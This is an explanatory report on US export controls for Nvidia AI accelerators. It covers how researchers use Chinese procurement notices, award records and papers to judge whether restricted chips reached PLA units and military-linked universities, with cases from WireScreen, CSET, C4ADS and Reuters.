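# Tracing restricted AI chips into Chinese supercomputers and military research: evidence, methods and enforcement

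## Which chips are restricted and what counts as diversion

The United States restricts the sale to China of its most powerful AI accelerators, processors built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The best known come from the American company Nvidia. Since the autumn of 2022, exporters have needed a licence to ship these chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issues the licences. The aim is to keep the chips out of weapons research and military supercomputing, and to stop China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), from getting AI models trained on them.

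Some restricted chips still reach China through diversion, which is the movement of a controlled chip to a user, place or purpose for which its export was not authorised. Officials, journalists and researchers look for evidence of diversion in procurement notices, scientific papers, shipping records and court files. This evidence is often ambiguous because Chinese organisations also hold large numbers of these chips lawfully. For example, a photograph of an Nvidia server in a Chinese laboratory is weak evidence of diversion unless one also knows which chip is inside, when the chip arrived and who bought it.

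Recent US documents use "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI, following an executive order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September 2026.

### What the chips are for

An accelerator repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds a third, doing thousands of these operations at once. Neural networks, the structure behind current AI models, consist mostly of these operations, as do many simulations of physical processes. Engineers can connect thousands of accelerators with fast links so that they work on one problem as a single machine.

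AI training can use low-precision numbers of 16 or even 8 bits, but a simulation of a nuclear explosion, or of air flowing over a hypersonic missile, usually needs 64 bits ("double precision") because small rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps. For that reason US officials long judged computers by their double-precision speed, which the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) called the most meaningful measure for high-performance machines. But a chip can now be excellent at training AI models even if it is poor at double precision.

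The present controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which sets out the uses that worried the agency. These include calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, as well as military systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence (the interception of communications). Accelerators are also useful for codebreaking, because testing guessed passwords or keys means repeating one short calculation on a huge number of candidates, each of which can run separately. The agency's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put more weight on AI models and their feared applications, including automatic target recognition and cyber attacks. In both documents, the agency that imposed the controls asserts that China uses advanced computing for weapons work and names a few supercomputers,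 but it does not trace any individual AI chip into a weapons programme.

### The thresholds and how to work them out

BIS needed a number to separate these chips from ordinary ones. It now uses total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the calculation amounts to multiplying the datasheet speed by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

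Nvidia rates its A100, released in 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits because the chip runs twice as fast. The H100, its successor, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion and has a TPP of 2,368.

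BIS calculates TPP from a chip's "dense" speed, which is measured without skipping zeros in the data. Nvidia's datasheets often headline a speed twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip zeros. Multiplying the H100's headline figure of 1,979 by 16 therefore gives a TPP above 31,000, double the correct value.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | TPP per mm² of chip |
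|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |

The A800 differs from the A100 only in how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and that difference kept it lawful for about a year. The October 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result to Chinese customers as the A800. The slower link makes a large cluster less efficient, but each chip still computes as fast as an A100.

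BIS closed the gap in October 2023, saying it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped the link-speed test and added a measure called performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not get around the limits by ordering more small chips. The upper tier, control number 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. The H20 falls below the 2,400 threshold by 32 points and the 3.2 threshold by about 0.3, margins narrow enough to show that it was designed to stay under the limits.

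Whether a chip shipment needed a licence depends partly on its date. The 2023 rule took general effect on 17 November 2023, but Nvidia told investors that the government had applied it to the company's main data-centre chips from 23 October. An A800 shipped to China in the summer of 2023 was not restricted by the chip thresholds then in force, but one shipped that Christmas needed a licence. The government had also restricted the A100 and H100 in a letter to Nvidia in August 2022, some weeks before the first public rule.

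Gaming cards, like other chips that their maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, fall outside 3A090 unless they reach a TPP of 4,800. Above that level, the 2023 rule let exporters use a licence exception after giving BIS 25 days' notice, though never for military users. A fast gaming card in a Chinese laboratory is therefore weak evidence of diversion until the laboratory's owner is known.

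### How the H20 and H200 stand in December 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025. These shipments were all lawful at the time. Epoch AI puts them at around 220,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that expresses mixed chips as the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's TPP, so the figure implies about 1.5 million chips.

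In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20, although the chip was below every published threshold. BIS can do this by telling a company directly that certain exports need a licence. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration reversed the decision three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. China's government then restricted imports of the chip.

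The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, is far above the threshold and has always needed a licence for China. BIS used to presume denial, but in January 2026 it began to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200 is below that TPP limit, while Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is above it. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

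Few of the H200 chips licensed for export reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, told a House committee on 14 July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported from the same testimony that a "very small quantity" had gone to the mainland and Hong Kong combined. In August Beijing allowed the first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each firm's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, so the allowance is not evidence that 100,000 chips entered China. Approvals outpaced deliveries, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce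 Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Nvidia still had US approval for the sales, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). An H200 found in a Chinese data centre may have been imported under licence during 2026, but one built after the halt would be much harder to explain as a licensed import.

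### Restrictions that depend on the user or the use

The thresholds concern only the item itself. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods, also restrict items based on their recipient or use. These restrictions can bar chips far below the 4,800 threshold.

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, listing requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than proof in court. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous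 vote.

In October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. They include seven national supercomputing centres, universities such as the Harbin Institute of Technology, and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university that builds supercomputers. The licence requirement for these organisations covers everything subject to the EAR, down to ordinary components. This includes many goods made abroad, which matters because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of Nvidia's chips. BIS claims authority over such products through "foreign direct product" rules, which apply when a factory outside the United States relies on specified American technology, software or equipment.

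The military end-use rule, section 744.21 of the EAR, applies even to organisations that are not named on any list. The version the Commerce Department adopted in 2020 requires a licence for a long list of goods when the exporter knows they are for a military end use or a military end user in China. Military end use means building an item into a weapon or other military article, or supporting the development, production, operation or maintenance of one. Military end users include the armed services, the national police, intelligence organisations, and anyone whose work is intended to support a military end use. The rule can therefore cover one laboratory at a civilian university with a missile contract but not another, which makes it hard for outsiders to apply.

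Section 744.23 sets a separate rule for supercomputers. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a covered chip or component will go into a supercomputer in China, or will help to run or repair one. No licence exception can override this requirement, and it applies whatever the owner's purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, as it stood in August 2026, defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision (32-bit), within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

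Nvidia rates the standard ("vector") units in the large-server version of the H100 at about 34 trillion double-precision or 67 trillion single-precision operations a second.

- Double precision: 100,000 trillion ÷ 34 trillion = about 2,940 chips.
- Single precision: 200,000 trillion ÷ 67 trillion = about 2,990 chips.

So roughly 3,000 H100s make a supercomputer by either route. The definition refers to maximum theoretical capacity, however, so it may include the H100's matrix units, which double its 64-bit speed. If it does, about 1,500 chips are enough. The chips fit easily within the volume limit, which is equivalent to 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. At eight to a server and four servers to a rack, 3,000 H100s fill about 94 racks.

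A cluster of 3,000 H100s is modest by the standards of AI companies, so commercial data centres can plainly fall under the definition. In 2023 BIS asked the public whether they increasingly would. A claim that a Chinese site "meets the US definition of a supercomputer" is therefore about the site's size and is not evidence of military use. Reported specifications give the H20 about 44 trillion single-precision operations a second but only about 1 trillion in double precision. Around 4,500 H20s would cross the single-precision threshold, but their low double-precision performance would make the machine poorly suited to simulating a warhead.

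### Ways a chip can reach a Chinese user

"Smuggled" describes only chips physically moved into China without the required licence, though writers often use it for any restricted chip there. The reported cases in Epoch AI's collection range from a college student with six chips to an alleged scheme involving about 80,000.

That larger scheme relied on transshipment, or shipping goods to their real destination through a third country. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of directing $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a pass-through company that forwarded servers to China. Much legitimate trade also passes through third countries, so a shipment via Singapore or Malaysia proves little without evidence of where it went next.

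A Chinese owner may also have bought chips before they were banned, such as an A100 in 2021, an A800 in early 2023 or an H20 in 2024. Later rules did not make those purchases unlawful, but those rules can still affect what the owner does with the chips, because the EAR cover transfers within a country as well as exports to it. If a company in Shanghai transfers its old A100s to NUDT, it can need a US licence to do so.

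The second-hand market also makes diversion harder to identify. Epoch AI notes that Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of chips under US export controls, so brokers advertise them fairly openly. A used A100 from such a broker might have entered China legally in 2021 or been smuggled in a suitcase in 2024. The buyer may not know which, and an outsider would usually need the serial number and the manufacturer's help to find out.

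Licensed sales, such as the H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, are lawful as long as the approved user keeps the chips and follows the approved terms. If the chips are then passed to an unapproved user, that counts as diversion.

With remote access, a Chinese developer rents time on accelerators abroad, for example in a Malaysian data centre, and uses them over the network, so no chip crosses the border. Epoch AI excludes this from its smuggling figures and in April 2026 described it as generally permitted, subject to checks on the customer and the use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has since brought large-scale rental under a licence requirement. Buying chips for a Chinese firm's own site abroad has needed a licence since November 2023, according to the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for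 Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Most of these routes leave the same trace, so investigators have trouble telling them apart. A research paper whose authors trained a model on "eight A100 GPUs" is consistent with smuggling, old stock, a used server or a rented one.

### What a claim of diversion has to establish

Suppose a PLA university publishes a tender in 2024 for a server with eight A100s. The conclusion that the Chinese military obtained banned chips illegally follows only if six things are true.

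1. The university asked for the chips. The tender proves this much. Buyers do cancel tenders, though, and some name a product only to indicate the performance they want.
2. A supplier won the contract. An award notice names the winner and often the price, but the winner may still fail to find the chips or may substitute something else.
3. The chips arrived. This takes an acceptance record, a serial number, a photograph or a witness.
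4. Somebody used them. Research papers and technical descriptions of a computer are the usual evidence, provided that the authors were not renting.
5. The use was military. For a PLA university the owner's identity goes a long way. For a civilian university or a company it takes evidence about the particular project.
6. The transaction broke a rule. The chip, the user or the use has to have needed a licence on the date in question, nobody had one, and some person within reach of US law was responsible.

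Evidence for a later link sometimes makes up for a gap earlier on. If a paper reports results from a named machine in the university's own basement, that shows the hardware arrived, even without a delivery note. But evidence for an early link never establishes a later one, which is a problem even for prosecutors. The headline figure in the Supermicro case is $2.5 billion, but Epoch AI points out that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China.

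The last two links, breach and military purpose, are independent of each other, though public argument often conflates them. An internet company that trains a video-recommendation system on smuggled B200s is party to a breach with no apparent military purpose. The US government can also report a suspected military purpose without alleging a breach, as it did when it put NUDT on the Entity List in 2015. It stated that the university had built the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers with American processors, and that the machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". There was no doubt that the hardware had arrived and was running, but the government did not publish the basis for its belief about the military purpose. The listing created a licence requirement for future sales to NUDT and did not address whether the earlier purchases were legal.

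## Finding purchases in Chinese procurement records

Chinese universities, ministries and many PLA units buy equipment by public tender. They publish a notice asking for bids and usually another naming the winner, and some of these notices specify Nvidia chips by model. Buyers write the notices for their own purposes, so there is seldom much doubt about what they wanted. But the public record usually ends when the contract is awarded or signed, before any chips are delivered.

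The PLA publishes purchase requests. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think it does so because it wants bids from commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry, which can only bid on work they can see. Most of the requests that *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. None was for a major weapons system.

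### Collecting and searching the notices

A researcher begins by downloading notices in bulk from government procurement sites, military procurement channels, university websites and commercial databases that copy them. Few of these notices mention restricted chips. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, searched more than 100,000 documents for an August 2024 New York Times investigation. According to C4ADS (2024), the search found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips.

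Searching for model names finds the most obvious cases, but a short string such as "A100" also matches unrelated products, and the search misses notices that describe a chip without naming it. Researchers therefore search for specifications too. A request for a chip that performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second fits the A100 if the link speed is 600 gigabytes per second, and the A800 if it is 400.

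The chip may also be one line in a long list of other goods. In late 2022, a PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan. The Wire China found four Nvidia workstations among the goods the builder had to supply, which a search of titles alone would have missed.

Researchers now use language models to help read the thousands of notices. Probasco and her colleagues used a keyword list and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to find AI-related requests, translate them and extract details, then checked a subset by hand. Anyone relying on a single notice should still read the original Chinese, because a translation can lose the difference between "A100" and "performance no lower than an A100".

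Researchers can also search by supplier. In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of Chinese partner firms with procurement awards. It found that at least 23 partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List for their military ties. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and one partner, Shandong Yiran, told the publication that none of its military contracts had. After finding a supplier match, a researcher still needs evidence of which products the contract covered.

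### Identifying the buyer

Universities sign procurement notices with their own names, but PLA units commonly sign as "Unit" followed by five digits, a cover number that conceals what the unit does. To identify the unit, researchers search for the number in older notices, court judgments, job advertisements and scientific papers that list it as an affiliation. They then compare the delivery address, telephone number and contact person across these sources. Several matches are more reliable than one, because the PLA has reassigned numbers over the years and different units can share a compound.

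Parent organisations also change. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, reasonably attributes a January 2024 tender to the PLA's Cyberspace Force, but the name is later than the tender. The force was created that April, when the PLA broke up its Strategic Support Force.

Some notices redact the buyer's name. According to The Wire China, this usually means the buyer is a sensitive, state-controlled organisation, and an unnamed university is often a military school. A redacted name is therefore grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't identify the buyer.

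### Telling a request from an award

A single purchase can produce half a dozen documents, each of which supports a different claim.

| Document | Usual Chinese term | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of procurement intent | 采购意向公开 | The buyer planned a purchase |
| Open tender or request for quotations | 公开招标, 询价 | The buyer asked for bids on stated terms |
| Notice of a failed tender | 废标公告 | This attempt ended without a contract |
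| Award notice | 中标公告, 成交公告 | A named supplier won, usually at a stated price |
| Contract notice | 合同公告 | The parties signed, sometimes with exact models |
| Acceptance record | 验收 | The buyer confirmed that the goods arrived |

Counting documents overstates the number of purchases unless the researcher groups the documents by project number. A buyer may also relist a failed tender, which makes one unmet need look like two.

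An award is better evidence of a purchase than a request, because Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Reuters). This check makes delivery more likely, but suppliers can still fail to deliver. An acceptance record would confirm delivery, but buyers seldom publish one.

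### Following one notice through the chain of proof

The notice behind Baptista's report is a good test because nearly everything in it is clear. On 21 October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an posted a procurement result on its website. The university researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry. It has been on the BIS Entity List since 2001.

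EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) reports that the university's School of Management chose Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology to supply two Nvidia H200 cards, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. The cards were priced at 437,350 yuan each, for a total of 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). The university itself disclosed both its request for the chips and the contract award, including the exact model and price.

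Reuters wrote that the university "bought" the chips, but the procurement result does not show whether they arrived or where they came from. Shaanxi Bosuan may have already had two H200s in stock, or it may have expected to find them later.

There is also no evidence that the cards were used, and the few details in the notice about their purpose suggest they were not bought for weapons work. A management school has many ordinary reasons to run AI models. Other departments could borrow the cards, but a claim that they did would need evidence.

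The case for an export-control breach is stronger than the case for military use. The H200 has always needed a licence for China, BIS presumes it will deny licence applications for this university, and the case-by-case review introduced in January 2026 excludes transactions involving the university. If two genuine H200s reached the School of Management, it is hard to see how they got there lawfully. They could have come from smugglers or from a batch licensed to a Chinese firm. The notice does not identify an exporter whom prosecutors could charge.

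### WireScreen's count of PLA records

John Costello, a former White House cyber official now at WireScreen, has done the most detailed search for AI chips in PLA notices. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*, released on 1 June 2026, covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific accelerator model. Costello wrote detailed case studies of 20 procurements and mapped 374 firms behind the transactions, from listed companies to shells with one employee.

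The buyers include the Rocket Force, the Air Force, the Cyberspace Force and the equipment department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Some of them used official military channels to publish notices naming Nvidia products, according to *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026).

WireScreen gives counts for four restricted models. The H800 is a variant of the H100, as the A800 is of the A100. The last column below shows when Nvidia could sell each model to ordinary Chinese customers without a licence.

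| Model | Records naming it | Period of unlicensed sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | 2020 to August 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Practically none |
| H800 | 17 | 2023, until October |

The A100 has the most records, 177, but they are weak evidence of diversion because Chinese firms imported the chip lawfully for two years and the records include requests from before the ban. WireScreen dates the A800's 70 records to the year or so when that chip was legal to sell, though even then exporters needed a licence to sell one to an Entity List buyer such as NUDT.

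The 58 H100 records are important despite their small number. The US government restricted the H100 in August 2022, before Nvidia was shipping it in volume, so China never built up a lawful stock. A supplier who delivered H100s to a PLA unit almost certainly got them through diversion. It is unclear how many of the 58 records led to a delivery.

NUDT awarded the biggest contract in the collection to Digital China, a technology distributor listed in Shenzhen, for a computing cluster of 474 nodes (individual servers). The price was 395.99 million yuan, roughly $55 million. That averages about 835,000 yuan a node, which could pay for a server with several accelerators. But the sum may also cover networking and storage, and WireScreen's announcement does not name the processor. The cluster would hold 3,792 accelerators if each node had eight, but it may have only ordinary processors. The contract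 is good evidence that a blacklisted military university can still place a very large order with a public company, but much weaker evidence about Nvidia chips.

Only a few notices state what the machines were for. In January 2024 a Beijing unit of the PLA's cyber arm sought four servers with A100s and required that they run hashcat, a password-cracking program that runs on graphics chips. Costello told The New York Times (*Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, 2026) that the unit most likely wanted to break into password-protected accounts. His suggestion that it might also be training an AI system to hack is conjecture. Defenders also use hashcat to test their own passwords, but this unit's place in the military makes an offensive purpose plausible.

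Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023, along with security equipment from four American makers, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. WireScreen considers the purchases consistent with a range for practicing network attacks. That is plausible, since a Chinese military unit has little reason to protect its own systems with American firewalls, but a range can also train defenders.

Costello also found that military buyers often asked for Nvidia accelerators inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, Chinese brands that the PLA approves. Researchers who sort records by server brand will misclassify these purchases as domestic equipment and overestimate how far the PLA has switched to Chinese technology.

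The awards do not prove that the PLA has these chips. According to the New York Times, the records document suppliers agreeing to deliver but not the final delivery. The Wire China, WireScreen's sister publication, likewise reported that the records do not indicate whether controlled items reached the military. Costello's claim to the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military therefore goes further than the records support.

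Outside evidence sometimes helps show whether a supplier delivered what it was contracted to. In 2022 the Chinese firm Sitonholy won a bid to supply accelerators to a cyber unit in Guangdong for 780,000 yuan. In 2024 the Commerce Department sanctioned the firm, saying it had acquired American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. The sanction does not show that Sitonholy delivered the accelerators in this contract.

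### CSET's reading of PLA requests

To study what the Chinese military wants AI to do, CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Later work extended the review into 2026. Because almost all of these documents are requests, they are good evidence of what PLA units asked for and why, but reveal little about what the PLA obtained.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick report that PLA units seeking American computing power most often tried to buy chips outright. They counted hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, and a smaller number for rented computing time.

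In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for "electromagnetic-characterization" and "infrared-characterization" modelling with Chinese language models of 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. This modelling presumably means working out how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. The number of chips fits the job. Retraining all of a model's parameters by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter, its correction and some running averages.

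- Memory needed for the larger model: 70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 gigabytes.
- Memory available: 16 chips × 80 gigabytes = 1,280 gigabytes.

Running the model would take about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, which two H100s can hold. The laboratory asked for more, about as many chips as it would need to retrain the model on its own data, though it may have wanted to run many copies at once. Either way, a military laboratory specifically requested a chip that China could not lawfully stockpile.

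A request from July 2025 is harder to interpret. A PLA buyer wanted a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", and McFaul and Bresnick suggest that it could help model weapons. The H20 is slow at double-precision arithmetic, which makes it a strange choice for physical simulation, though it could run an AI model well enough. A supplier could also have filled the order from H20s that China had imported lawfully before April 2025.

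McFaul and Bresnick write that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from their documents. They also found that many requests require domestic technology. WireScreen adds the awards that CSET's collection lacks. But the two projects do not independently confirm each other, because both use notices from overlapping years that the PLA chose to publish, probably including many of the same ones.

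### Purchases by universities

University notices are easier to find than military ones and more often include the contract award. Their usual weakness as evidence is that the chips may be old stock from before the export controls, or that the buyer's link to the military is unclear.

Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents for an early investigation, published in April 2024 and carried by the Taipei Times. It found that ten Chinese organisations had acquired restricted Nvidia chips in servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. Suppliers fulfilled the tenders between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, after the tighter US rule took effect on 17 November. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a space science centre and the Hubei Earthquake Administration. All eleven sellers were little-known Chinese retailers.

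Nvidia replied that the products had been exported and widely available before the rule changed. That is the most likely explanation for an order filled three days after the change. According to the South China Morning Post version of the report, Reuters could not determine whether the sellers had used stock from before the change. The investigation showed that restricted chips were available in China after the ban, but not that anyone had smuggled them.

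This objection is much weaker for the H200. NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* (2025), another syndicated Reuters report, drew on more than 100 tenders and academic papers from a time when BIS still presumed it would deny export licences for the chip. In August 2025, the PLA Air Force Medical University issued a tender for eight H200s to use in medical AI and monitoring disease outbreaks. Reuters concluded that H200s were "already making their way into the hands" of the PLA and closely linked universities. The tender is only a request, so it cannot support that conclusion by itself. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, a civilian institution, advertised that his laboratory owned eight H200s, which is far better evidence that the chips had reached China.

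In March 2026 Baptista reported that four universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips over the previous year. Two of them, Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology, belong to the Seven Sons. Beihang announced that it had bought a workstation with four A100s, and Harbin announced that it had bought a system with eight. Another two universities had sought similar machines, but it is unclear whether they obtained them.

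*Supermicro Servers With Nvidia GPUs Sold To China Military-Linked Universities*, an article in the trade publication CRN, raises the old-stock objection again. It says the A100 remained available until early 2024, so the servers might have reached China legally. The relevant cutoff for China is August 2022, but the objection holds for anything shipped before then. It is weaker for the sale to Beihang, because passing even old stock to a university on the Entity List can require a US licence.

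C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found that universities and research institutions procured at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth 11.94 million yuan ($1.7 million), between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. The average of about 213,000 yuan a chip is more than twice what some Chinese buyers paid for A100s in 2026, so the total probably includes newer models or the servers housing the chips.

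The examples that C4ADS printed vary in how clearly they show a purchase of restricted chips. One is a contract for four A100s at a state telecommunications institute. Another, at Shanghai Maritime University, was still a tender, as C4ADS notes. A third, at Peking University's health science centre, involves an Nvidia network switch and a Huawei server but mentions no Nvidia accelerator. The military connections are often distant too. For example, C4ADS describes Peking University's ties to the defence industry as indirect.

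Baptista's November 2026 report on Northwestern Polytechnical drew on 26 records from that year and gives enough detail to compare prices.

| Buyer | Chips | Price (yuan) | Price per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 437,350 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 86,000 |
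| Public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100 | 484,800 | 80,800 |

Prices help show whether an award is realistic. In the table, the H200 costs more than the H100, and both cost far more than the older chips, as expected if suppliers were quoting for real hardware. The A800 is an exception, since Beihang paid over 40% more for each one than other buyers paid for an A100, which computes just as fast. A larger mismatch, such as an H200 at the price of an A100, would suggest a mistake in the notice or a seller who had no H200. The five orders were small, totaling 19 chips, of which only six were for universities in the Seven Sons.

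In June 2026, Bloomberg published a review of demand from institutions that support the armed forces. It found at least seven such universities seeking H200s, two of them on the Entity List, but could not establish whether any of the seven had obtained the chips. It also identified more than 25 universities and laboratories with military ties that were using or seeking older Nvidia chips, though those records go back to 2011 and cover many years of lawful trade. Several blacklisted institutions stated on their websites that they already used the older chips. Bloomberg found no evidence of export violations.

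### What the public records miss

The method's errors can overstate or understate diversion. Failed tenders lead it to overstate diversion, because the same purchase may be listed more than once. After the US controls of 2022 and 2023, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a leading research institute of the PLA's cyber arm, could not complete some of its bids for American AI hardware and had to relist them in another form, according to the New York Times. A simple count of notices would make the institute's trouble getting chips look like growing demand. Costello treats the episode as evidence that the controls slowed the PLA, and estimates that the military took about a year to adapt.

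In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans and company disclosures and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan, about $3 billion, built around restricted Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) explains that the total covers plans and signed contracts as well as finished installations, and includes the cost of buildings and power supply. The $3 billion is therefore not the value of diverted chips. One site in Gansu province expected thousands of chips by the end of the year, but Reuters could not tell whether they had arrived.

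Secrecy, by contrast, leads to undercounting. CSET's collection contains no classified documents, and militaries are least likely to advertise their most sensitive projects. Reuters noted in 2024 that the public databases cover only a fraction of what Chinese state bodies buy. C4ADS (2026) argues that its own figures "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the available documents and buyers tend to bundle chips into much larger contracts. That is probably right, but the size of the shortfall is unknown, so a researcher cannot extrapolate a national total from a count of 56 chips in half a year.

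Records also disappear from the web. Probasco and her colleagues write that the requests they studied are no longer accessible online. They don't cite individual documents, partly because the material is sensitive, so readers have to trust their quotations or write to them. Costello's full report is available on request, and C4ADS cites its own data holdings for several examples. In a new search, researchers can keep the evidence available by saving each notice the day they find it, with its web address, project number and attachments.

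Disappearing records also distort trends. If the PLA publishes fewer notices or removes more of them, the number naming Nvidia falls even when purchases hold steady. A drop after a new US rule might mean that the rule worked, or that buyers had learned to leave out the model name.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has responded to several of these reports by arguing that the quantities are small and that the Chinese military can use domestic chips. Its spokesperson told The Wire China that the idea of the PLA relying on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" was "as silly as it is untrue", since China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications "with millions to spare". Another spokesman, John Rizzo, told the New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far beyond the quantities in WireScreen's records. He added that procurement documents also show the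 military asking for Huawei chips.

Nvidia is right that the orders are small and do not show dependence, but public notices cannot confirm the figure of "a few dozen". They omit classified purchases and any others the PLA chose not to publish, so they cannot establish a maximum. They also cannot establish how many were delivered.

The researchers' main answer is that this work needs only a small number of chips. Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Bloomberg that one server with eight chips could adapt a leading open Chinese model for military uses such as autonomous weapons or cyber operations. The notices support his point. Four servers are enough for a unit to crack passwords, and the laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted enough memory to retrain a 70-billion-parameter model. Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips applies to building a frontier model from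 scratch, which none of these notices describes.

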